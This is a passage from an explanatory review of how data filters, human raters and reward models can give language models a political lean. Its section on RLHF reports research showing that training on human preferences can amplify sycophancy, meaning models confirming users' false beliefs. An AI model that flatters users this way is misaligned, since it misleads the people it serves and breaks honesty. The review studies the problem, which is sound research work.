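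ratio after filtering = ratio before × (share of left-leaning text kept / share of right-leaning text kept)

Ceron and colleagues didn't measure the unfiltered crawl, so we don't know what Dolma3's left-to-right ratio of 1.77 was before filtering. If the filter removed 10% of left-leaning pages and 20% of right-leaning ones, it multiplied the ratio by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the original ratio was 1.57. If it removed the same share from each side, the ratio was already 1.77.

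Dolma3 and Dolmino3 come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because developers filtered Dolmino3 more heavily, but the two mixes also draw on different sources. The ratio of left- to right-leaning documents falls from 1.77 in Dolma3 to 1.66 in Dolmino3. If Dolmino3 were a filtered copy of Dolma3, this would mean that the extra filtering kept right-leaning documents about 7% more often than left-leaning ones, which would count against the idea that stricter filtering pushes a dataset to the left. However, the different sources could easily produce a change this small, or hide a larger effect of filtering in the opposite direction.

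Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a dataset's overall politics. They point out that positions on eight policy issues are similar across the four pre-training sets, with an average correlation of 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated of the four, also have higher left-to-right ratios than the Olmo sets. This makes it less likely that filtering is the main source of the lean, but filtering could still have a substantial effect. The correlation compares the pattern across issues, so it would stay the same if filtering moved every issue equally far to the left.

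The fine-tuning set has by far the largest imbalance. Other language models wrote many of its answers, and their leanings may have carried over, so filters are not the obvious explanation.

A dataset's lean seems to affect a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it and found an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight policy issues, and the one for the Pile (0.66) was not statistically significant. Because the datasets closely resemble one another, a model's positions would probably also correlate with those of a dataset it wasn't trained on. The result is consistent with models learning their politics from their data, but it can't show how much changing one filter would change a model.

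### How a quality classifier scores a page

Knowing what the classifier calculates helps explain why a quality filter might affect one side more. The three common designs differ mostly in where their standard of quality comes from.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from a comparison between trusted text and ordinary web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They took equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended as good examples, and random pages from Common Crawl as bad ones. The classifier then counts the words and word pairs in a page and combines the counts into a score:

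score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x reflects how often a word or pair occurs, and each w is a weight the classifier learns from the examples. A pair such as "officials said" would probably get a positive weight because it is more common in newspapers than on random pages, while "free shipping" would get a negative one. The score is the estimated probability that the page came from the trusted collection. OpenAI used the scores to set each page's chance of staying in the data, whereas other developers remove every page that scores below a cutoff.

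The trusted collection had its own political leaning. Its Reddit-recommended pages came most often from outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, although the Daily Mail was also in the top ten. Gururangan and colleagues note that 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal in 2016 and 19% as conservative. A classifier trained on these pages could learn one side's vocabulary along with the style of professional journalism.

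FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, relies on a language model's scores instead of a trusted collection. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, its developers first had a large model score half a million pieces of text for educational quality. They then trained a model that needed much less computing power to predict those scores, ran it on the rest of the dataset, and kept text that scored at least 3 out of 5. Only 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 scores that high, even though developers had already cleaned the dataset. A large model might recognise a vaccine hoax and give it a low score, which would make this filter more sensitive to accuracy than the GPT-3 filter. It might also give low scores to political positions it has learned to disfavour.

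The third design comes from DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing ways to build training data. The Olmo 3 filter, whose good examples the first section described, is based on this design. The classifier uses fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists across a page, and calculates how closely the result matches the good examples. The Olmo version keeps a page if its score exceeds a threshold set for its topic, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

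Separate thresholds for each topic keep the filter from ranking sermons against explanations of science, but they don't prevent skew within a topic. An essay on gun rights and one on renewable energy may both count as politics, and the one whose vocabulary is closer to the good examples will rank higher.

### Whose writing the older quality filters dropped

Researchers have audited several early filters for social bias, but mostly by wealth, occupation, dialect or region. Developers have since moved on to other classifiers, so these audits are now largely of historical interest, though they include the best evidence so far on politics and accuracy.

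Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched each school with data on its area and found that articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. For example, a 14-percentage-point increase in a county's urban population was associated with a one-point increase in the average score.

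An additional analysis in the paper's appendix includes politics. With education, home values, school size and other factors held constant, schools in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016 scored lower, by about 2.3 points for every 20-percentage-point difference in the Republican vote. With votes included, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues consider wealth and geography more plausible explanations than parents' politics, and left votes out of their main analysis.

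That is a reasonable choice for students' writing, much of which is about sport and school events. An article's politics can't be inferred from its county's vote either, since a teenager in a Republican county may well write a left-leaning article. But as the second section explained, a filter can widen the removal gap through style alone, so the lower scores matter even if politics didn't cause them.

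In the same paper, Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter responds to accuracy. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and found no significant difference in the scores. One article that scored 0.98 called Covid-19 a "so-called" pandemic and claimed that the global elite wanted to cull the masses.

This finding undermines the usual defence of a removal gap, which is that one side publishes more false text. In the formula from the second section, the base-rate difference contributes Δp·(mean t − mean f) to the gap. If the filter removes false and accurate text at about the same rate (t ≈ f), this term is close to zero. Even if t were five percentage points higher than f, a ten-point difference in base rates would add only half a percentage point to the gap. So if the GPT-3 filter did remove more right-leaning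 text, the right's higher rate of falsehood would explain very little of the gap.

The test is limited because it relied on ratings of whole outlets and covered only one filter design. A filter like FineWeb-Edu's might distinguish hoaxes from sound reporting much better.

Subject matter affected the filter's scores much more than accuracy did. The students' opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. In a set of English exam essays, the filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks, but they averaged 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.05 for essays on group travel.

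Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found similar effects of topic across 10.3 million websites. They used the sites' "about" pages to identify who made them, then tested ten quality and English-language filters on a page from each site. One filter was a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 32% of the pages from news and media sites remained. Removing the bottom 10% eliminated 20% of the pages from real estate sites. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

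Lucy and colleagues didn't measure political leaning, but their results for some categories suggest that filters could favour either side. The right-leaning documents in Ceron and colleagues' samples often concern Christianity, taxation and gun laws, while the left-leaning ones often concern minority rights and renewable energy. A filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia kept 19% of pages from church and religious sites when it kept 10% overall, which might increase the share of right-leaning text. A different classifier trained on Wikipedia kept more pages from research and university sites, which might increase the share of left-leaning text. The two filters' scores were only weakly related across topics, although both were trained on Wikipedia, so "quality filtering" can't be assumed to have one political direction.

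### Word lists and toxicity scores

Toxicity filters need separate treatment because they aren't designed to measure accuracy. Most definitions of toxicity cover a true statement that contains an insult but not a polite lie.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the bad-word list removed from C4. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's developers dropped every document that contained a listed word, which reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million. This removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

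Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the dropped documents by vocabulary, and only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list also removed 42% of documents that a language model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that many were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

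The filter probably removed more left-leaning text than right-leaning text, given how often left-leaning documents discuss LGBTQ rights. But conservative arguments against same-sex marriage contain the same words, and Dodge and colleagues didn't sort the removed pages by political side. The case still shows that a filter can remove many accurate political pages without anyone intending a political effect.

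Classifiers avoid some of these errors by scoring the whole text. A widely used one is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which was trained on online comments that people had labelled as insulting, obscene or threatening. Those people's politics may affect the labels. Perspective scores a text from 0 to 1, and its documentation suggests cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, so developers have much freedom in how much they remove.

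In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such filtering by training 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. Removing toxic text made the models' output less toxic but worsened their performance on a range of other tasks. Removing low-quality text improved performance but increased toxic output. One reason may be that toxic documents had higher quality scores on average than non-toxic ones. Books, for example, scored high on both toxicity and quality.

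These opposite effects matter for an audit because most developers use several filters in sequence. If a quality filter favours books and newspapers, a toxicity filter then has more novels and crime reports to remove. The combined effect on each political side could differ from what separate tests would suggest, and Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each filter in isolation.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made an existing model less toxic through further training or by controlling its output, rather than by filtering pre-training data. The model became worse at predicting harmless text, especially when the text mentioned minority identities. With one method, prediction error (measured as perplexity) rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned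 minorities. Xu and colleagues trace this to labels that too often marked African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic. This is the same problem as label bias in a filter for falsehoods, and stronger detoxification made it worse.

### The missing comparison

No known audit reports how often a filter removes left-leaning and right-leaning pages of equal accuracy. Without one, it is unclear even which side loses more text overall. The results from Republican counties suggest that the GPT-3 filter removed more right-leaning text, while the losses from C4's word list suggest that it removed more left-leaning text. Neither audit measured the politics of the pages themselves.

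Existing work also doesn't show how current filters treat accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues' test suggests that if the GPT-3 filter removed more text from one side, accuracy would explain little of the difference, but that filter is six years old. For FineWeb-Edu or the Olmo 3 pipeline, such a difference could come from falsehoods, style, subject matter or political opinions, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

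Gururangan and colleagues had the data for the missing comparison but did not make it. Their list of news outlets records political leaning as well as factuality, and they had already scored about 17,600 articles. Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning articles within the highly factual group would have given a first estimate of unequal treatment, although it would have relied on one rater's opinion of whole outlets. For a newer filter, an outsider could start with Olmo 3's public data and code, but would also need political pages reliably labeled for accuracy.

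## Do raters' politics affect their judgments?

People have to label those pages, and their politics may affect the labels. Developers mostly ask raters to judge whether a text is toxic, whether it is accurate, and which of two answers is better. Raters' politics clearly affect their judgments of toxicity. With accuracy, politics strongly affects which claims people check and whose corrections they find helpful. The evidence on preferences between answers is more indirect.

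### Is this toxic?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English. In a second study, closer to how developers build a dataset, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. Participants also answered questions about seven attitudes: support for free speech even when it offends, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, belief in one "correct" English, empathy and altruism.

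Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37), but they found the swearing more offensive (0.17). Racist beliefs (−0.51) predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts better than conservatism did, so the political difference partly reflects more specific attitudes. In the first study, politics made almost no difference to ratings of African American English. In the second, where some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs, conservatives rated them more offensive and more racist. The difference was especially large for posts with a reclaimed slur, a word that some members of the insulted group use among themselves.

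So neither side is stricter in general. A more conservative panel would probably produce a filter that removes more swearing and dialect but fewer anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues also compared the raters with Perspective, the toxicity classifier from the previous section. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was only borderline significant, but it doesn't support the idea that Perspective simply copies liberal raters.

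Newer studies also find political differences. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 people label posts about the 2024 US election, and raters further to the right applied the label "hate speech" more often. The sample is small, and the definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation. A rater who thinks an accusation against a favoured candidate is false could therefore call it hate speech, so the label may reflect judgments of accuracy as well as toxicity.

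For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent each judged whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or irrelevant. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.40 between Republicans and independents.

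Each comment had only one Republican rater, so these figures can't show whether Republicans share a different view or are just less consistent. But the researchers also trained a separate model on each group's labels and ran all three on new comments. The Democratic and independent models agreed at 0.67, while the Republican model agreed with each of them at 0.57. Training tends to average out random mistakes, so the remaining gap suggests the Republicans' labels differed systematically and that the model learned the difference.

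Raters also divide along lines other than politics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) traces polarized toxicity and hate-speech labels most consistently to raters' ethnicity and gender. A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could still be unbalanced on those traits.

### Is this accurate?

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand analysed data from Birdwatch, the pilot that became X's Community Notes. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democratic volunteers were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's. Republican volunteers were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's.

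Volunteers also rated each other's corrections along party lines. The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last two are weighted averages of them.

| Author of the correction | Democrats who rated it helpful | Republicans who rated it helpful | Panel that is half Democratic | Panel that is 70% Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 83.1% | 25.9% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
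| Republican | 43.3% | 87.1% | 65.2% | 56.4% |

The half-Democratic panel prefers the Republicans' corrections, but the 70% Democratic panel prefers the Democrats'. These averages are only illustrative, because volunteers chose which corrections to rate. Still, they show that changing a panel's composition can reverse its preference even when no rater's opinion changes.

Partisan volunteers can still find real falsehoods. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, and at least one fact-checker considered the tweet misleading in 86% of cases. Rand suggests the two sides could police each other, although a side with fewer volunteers would miss more of the other side's falsehoods. Developers can avoid this problem by assigning texts to raters at random.

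Being told who wrote a text can also change how people judge it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. Different groups were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, or both working together, and a control group saw no label. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, fallacious comments averaged 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when labelled as human-written. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. The human label therefore cut the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5.

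Three language models gave similar ratings under every label, but they weren't better judges than people who saw no label. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nahar and colleagues chose politically neutral topics and labeled the texts as written by a human or an AI. Their experiment therefore can't show that a party's name would sway people as much, or that models would ignore it. It is still a good reason to hide the source from raters who are supposed to judge only the text.

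### Which answer is better?

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers may reward the one that agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model confirms it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the confirming one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A reward model trained on these choices gives confirming answers a higher score. In the simplest case, where all confirming answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, further training has this effect:

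odds of confirming after training = odds before × (raters' odds)^β

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers over staying close to the original model. Before training, the model confirms the false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). After training, it does so 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 5. The model's tendency to agree can therefore become stronger than the raters' own preference.

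Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that confirm a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 confirming and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The confirming answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. Training can thus amplify a preference for truth as well as a preference for agreement.

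A model can flatter conservatives and liberals equally, so sycophancy doesn't itself favour a political side. But Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because they find it supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes could lead to unequal treatment. If most raters lean left, they might reward answers that confirm false claims popular on the left and answers that correct false claims popular on the right. The researchers expect shared mistakes to matter most when the person who writes a request also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

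*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions reward models favour. Seven public reward models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme ideologies less well. The models ranked the political parties in a similar order (an average rank correlation of 0.83), and instructions to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

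This doesn't fit the idea that reward models simply favour liberal opinions, but the method itself may favour moderate groups. When a reward model has no real preference among the answers to a question, it gives them similar scores, and the resulting percentages look more like the answers of a divided group than those of a group whose members mostly agree. Elle also ran the tests in 2024, and at least one of the seven models, Starling, learned from AI feedback, so the results are weak evidence about human raters. The next section covers reward models trained only on facts.

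### How a majority vote hides disagreement

Developers often combine several raters' labels by majority vote. Suppose 70% of a panel leans left and 30% leans right, and everyone judges the same 100 posts. The two sides agree on 80. On another 10, every left-leaning rater says "toxic" and every right-leaning rater says "acceptable". On the last 10, they say the reverse. The left-leaning majority wins all 20 disputed votes, so the final labels match the left-leaning raters' judgments on all 100 posts but the right-leaning raters' on only 80.

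The final labels don't show whether a vote was unanimous or split 70–30. If the 70% majority agrees with every label and the right-leaning 30% agrees with 80% of them, average agreement is 94% (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80), which looks excellent. A developer who dismisses raters for often disagreeing with the majority could lose all the right-leaning ones.

Adding raters from the same left-leaning pool makes a left-wing majority more likely. If the developer picks raters at random, the left has a majority on 78% of three-person panels, 84% of five-person panels and almost all panels of 101. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which extra labels wouldn't correct, but they haven't yet tested this.

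Majority voting can also remove the most contested items. In Pofcher and colleagues' study, the three raters gave three different labels to 11.3% of the comments, so the combined training data doesn't include them.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

The level of agreement among raters doesn't show whether their politics affect their judgments. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about Covid-19 vaccination. Raters' party significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the paper treats as a subjective judgment. Party had no significant effect on whether they thought the commenter had been vaccinated, even though raters agreed less on that question (0.43, compared with 0.51 for the subject).

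For factual questions, averaging is defensible if raters are right more often than not and err independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if the left-leaning 70% of a pool all believe a false claim and the other 30% reject it, a five-person panel will be right only 16% of the time, and a larger panel will do even worse. A developer should compare factual labels by party before combining them. Where the sides differ consistently, the developer needs to consult the evidence rather than rely on a vote.

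Questions about values have no correct answer for the average rating to approach. A vote on whether swearing is acceptable only measures what the panel finds acceptable. Such a vote can be a reasonable way to set a rule if the panel represents the people the rule will affect and the developer presents the result as their preference. Otherwise, it is better to keep the full spread of ratings, as Sap and colleagues recommend. When a question mixes facts and values, raters can judge the two separately, for example by rating whether an answer's statistics are right and whether they like its conclusion. Panels designed to cancel out bias, which a later section examines, are mainly useful for the factual part.

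### Who the raters are

Little is publicly known about the politics of the raters that developers hire. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually contain requests, answers and the raters' choices, but don't reliably identify the raters. Without a record of each rater's politics, an outsider can't recalculate the labels for a more balanced panel.

Research panels can easily end up politically unbalanced. Sap and colleagues recruited for political diversity, but their larger sample was still 59% liberal and 29% conservative. They also report that the creators of some hate-speech datasets deliberately chose raters with liberal views. Commercial workforces may have a quite different political mix, especially if many workers live outside the United States.

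Replacing people with AI raters doesn't necessarily remove the political lean. In Pofcher and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini without extra training matched 59.6% of Democrats' labels, 58.6% of independents' and 55.2% of Republicans'. Two other models showed similar gaps. These were small models from 2024 or earlier judging one sensitive topic, so the figures may not apply to the models developers now use as raters.

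AI raters tend to be consistent. On Wang and colleagues' election posts, agreement was 0.70 among the best combinations of models and 0.62 among the best sets of human labels. As with fact-checkers, though, agreement may reflect a shared bias. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. This could reduce the reward for flattery, but an AI rater has learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so it may have picked up the same preferences. If a developer relies on one model, as the Olmo 3 team did with GPT-4.1 for part of its data, any political lean in that model can affect every label it assigns, and there are no other raters whose disagreement could reveal the lean.

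## Does training a model to prefer truth shift its politics?

A developer who worries about raters' politics could train a reward model on facts instead of opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and found that the resulting models still tended to score left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Most of the political statements they print as samples express values and are neither true nor false, so the result doesn't show that the left is more truthful. The models probably learned the lean before the researchers trained them on facts, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would confirm this or rule it out.

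### Training on facts, testing on politics

Fulay and colleagues used four collections of true and false statements. FEVER covers people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. TruthfulQA has questions that tend to draw false answers, such as what happens if you say "Bloody Mary" three times in front of a mirror. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, which has 4,000 simple statements such as "orangutans are great apes" (true) and "chameleons cannot change color" (false).

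The researchers paired true and false statements from four collections and trained reward models to score the true ones higher. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each of the 12 combinations of base model and collection, they trained a reward model five times, on different splits of the data.

They then scored TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide.

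Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. If each combination were an independent coin toss, left-leaning statements would score higher in at least 11 of them about 0.3% of the time. But all 12 used the same family of base models and the same political statements, so a single quirk in either could explain nearly all of the results.

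### Which topics leaned which way

The lean varied by topic. The gap for each topic is the sum of the paper's single coefficient for political side and its adjustment for that topic. In the table, a negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The last column covers three ordinary reward models trained on human preferences, which also leaned left overall.

| Topic | Gap in truth-trained models | Gap in ordinary models |
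|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Taxation | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 | −0.483 |

Reward scores have no fixed unit, so the ordinary models' larger numbers do not show that they are several times as biased. A model that trained for longer or on easier pairs may spread its scores more widely. Comparing the signs, or the order of topics within a column, is safer. Both kinds of model favoured the right on taxation, but only the truth-trained ones favoured it on the death penalty.

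The gaps in the truth-trained models are also small. By the formula in the first section, a gap of 0.232 means that the model predicts a preference for the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.031 means it does so barely more than 50% of the time.

### What the researchers' own checks rule out

The models are unlikely to have learned their political lean from explicit political claims in the truth datasets, because Fulay and colleagues filtered out political content before training. They searched the datasets for political keywords, read the matches, and used GPT-3.5 as a second check. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset was political, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. The check didn't cover the models' earlier training data.

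The researchers also tested whether stylistic clues could explain the lean. If words such as "not" are more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a model could favour the left just by scoring those words lower. On each collection, they trained a much simpler model that only counts sequences of up to three words. This model also leaned left on the statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, so style may well explain the reward models' lean there. On the other three collections, the simpler model's lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

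That makes particular words an unlikely explanation for most of the lean, but it doesn't rule out broader differences in style. The counting model uses only the words in its training examples, while a Pythia model has also learned from a huge body of text which words have similar meanings. Many of the false FEVER statements printed in the paper deny or restrict something, such as one that calls the sprinter Usain Bolt "incapable of competing in sports". A Pythia model could learn from these to give negative statements lower scores in general. Several of the printed right-leaning statements are negative, including one that universal basic income discourages work.

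Some evidence suggests that models can confuse negation with falsehood. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined classifiers designed to detect truth from a model's internal calculations. At the early stages of those calculations, the classifiers mostly responded to whether a sentence was affirmative or negated. At later stages, they responded more to truth itself, so this confusion is possible in Fulay's models but not inevitable.

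### Are the left-leaning statements more accurate?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that an honest model has to lean left. Denying climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right, so a model that corrects these denials will look biased. He cites Fulay's result as support, and suggests it arises because accepting the scientific consensus on such issues is also the liberal position.

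His argument is reasonable for factual disputes, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. Of the nine TwinViews pairs printed in the paper, only those on clean energy and universal basic income depend much on factual predictions. The rest are mostly value questions about what the law or the government should do.

The differences between topics also fit poorly with the idea that accuracy drives the lean. If it did, the lean should be strongest where the evidence most clearly favours the left, and climate change is the obvious candidate. But the truth-trained models' gap on climate change was less than a third of their gap on labor unions, where disagreement is largely about values.

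If models leaned left only because they were accurate, their mistakes shouldn't lean left too. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) had four language models answer questions about news articles, then classified the politics of sentences the models made up. Even when the article leaned right, 60% to 66% of the made-up sentences with a political lean leaned left. This suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is modest because a sentence with no basis in the article may still be true.

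### Did the test statements favour the left?

GPT-3.5 might have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively than the right-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues report that they told it to keep the statements in each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt they published doesn't include that instruction. When they asked a small language model to classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements used the left's style, such as one that defends school choice in terms of parents' "values and preferences".

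The type of statement could also affect the measured lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss voting questionnaire with their answers to Swiss referendum questions. The models were centre-left on the questionnaire but closer to the centre on the referendums, which involve concrete policies and trade-offs. Most TwinViews statements are broad one-sentence positions, so they may produce a stronger lean than detailed policies would.

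Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, adds that tests which force a model to agree or disagree can produce a political lean that disappears when the model can present both sides. A reward model likewise has to score every statement. It might score a left-leaning slogan slightly above a right-leaning one but a balanced answer above both, in which case a chatbot trained with it would give balanced answers.

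### Are small models just learning quirks?

These Pythia models are all small by current standards, and a small model might learn an accidental feature of the truth data instead of truth. Under the simplest version of this explanation, the political lean should shrink as models improve, but it usually grew.

However, that growth isn't specific to training on truth. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' answers with the positions of German parties and found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar shift with size on a political questionnaire. We can't tell from this trend whether larger models lean further left because they are better at recognising accurate claims or because they are better at learning which opinions usually appear in well-written text.

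### What the models had already learned

A language model learns which kinds of text tend to occur together. If the encyclopedias, newspapers and science pages in its training data express left-leaning views more often than other pages, training it to prefer factual-sounding statements could also raise the scores it gives left-leaning ones. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News (2024) that language models learn "entangled representations", which can produce unintended biases like this.

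The small amount of truth training makes this more plausible. The collection that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote has about 2,000 pairs, and the researchers trained on 80% of them once, in batches of 128, which comes to about 13 updates of the model. Almost everything the model has learned about labor unions or the death penalty must come from its earlier training.

It is less clear that this earlier training gave Pythia a left-wing slant. The Pile, its training set, has more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, but Ceron and colleagues found that a larger Pythia model's political positions were weak and mixed. Its answers even slightly favoured restricting migration. However, base models answer questionnaires poorly, so the model may still have associated a factual style with the left without its answers showing it.

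*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reward models keep values from their base models. The researchers examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love".

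Those reward models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. In tests with another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after the same number of comparisons.

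The researchers also found the difference before any reward training. Their method starts from the probability that each base model gives to the same word:

implied reward = log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

If Gemma gives a word a 5% chance and Llama gives it 20%, a reward model would have to favour that word to turn Gemma into Llama. The implied reward is log(20/5), or about 1.39. With the scores adjusted so that very rare words didn't dominate, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different-sized Llama and Gemma models.

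Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models' bias comes from pretraining. That conclusion is slightly too strong for political bias, because they didn't measure left–right positions. In their test of words for moral concerns, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so neither group of models matches one side. Inheritance from pretraining can explain how a truth-trained reward model acquires a political lean, but not why it leans left.

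### Evidence from newer models

No known study repeats Fulay's experiment with current base models. The closest is *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026), which tests eight chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, rather than the models themselves. The probes use the numbers a model calculates internally to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements were uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia. On similar facts, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 94–99% of the time.

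The researchers then applied the probes to 360 contested claims on topics such as climate change, Covid-19 and election integrity. The main Llama probe gave the claims they expected liberals to endorse a median 86% probability of being true. When a prompt told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median for the same claims fell well below 50%. The probe was still accurate on ordinary facts.

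A prompt can't change whether a claim is true, so on contested topics the probe must partly respond to something else, perhaps whether the person the model is imitating would agree. Accuracy could still explain some of the lean that appears without the prompt, since many of the liberal claims may be true, but Kozlowski and colleagues didn't label which claims were. They also tested only models that had been trained further after pretraining, so their results can't show whether the lean began in the base model.

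### An experiment that could decide

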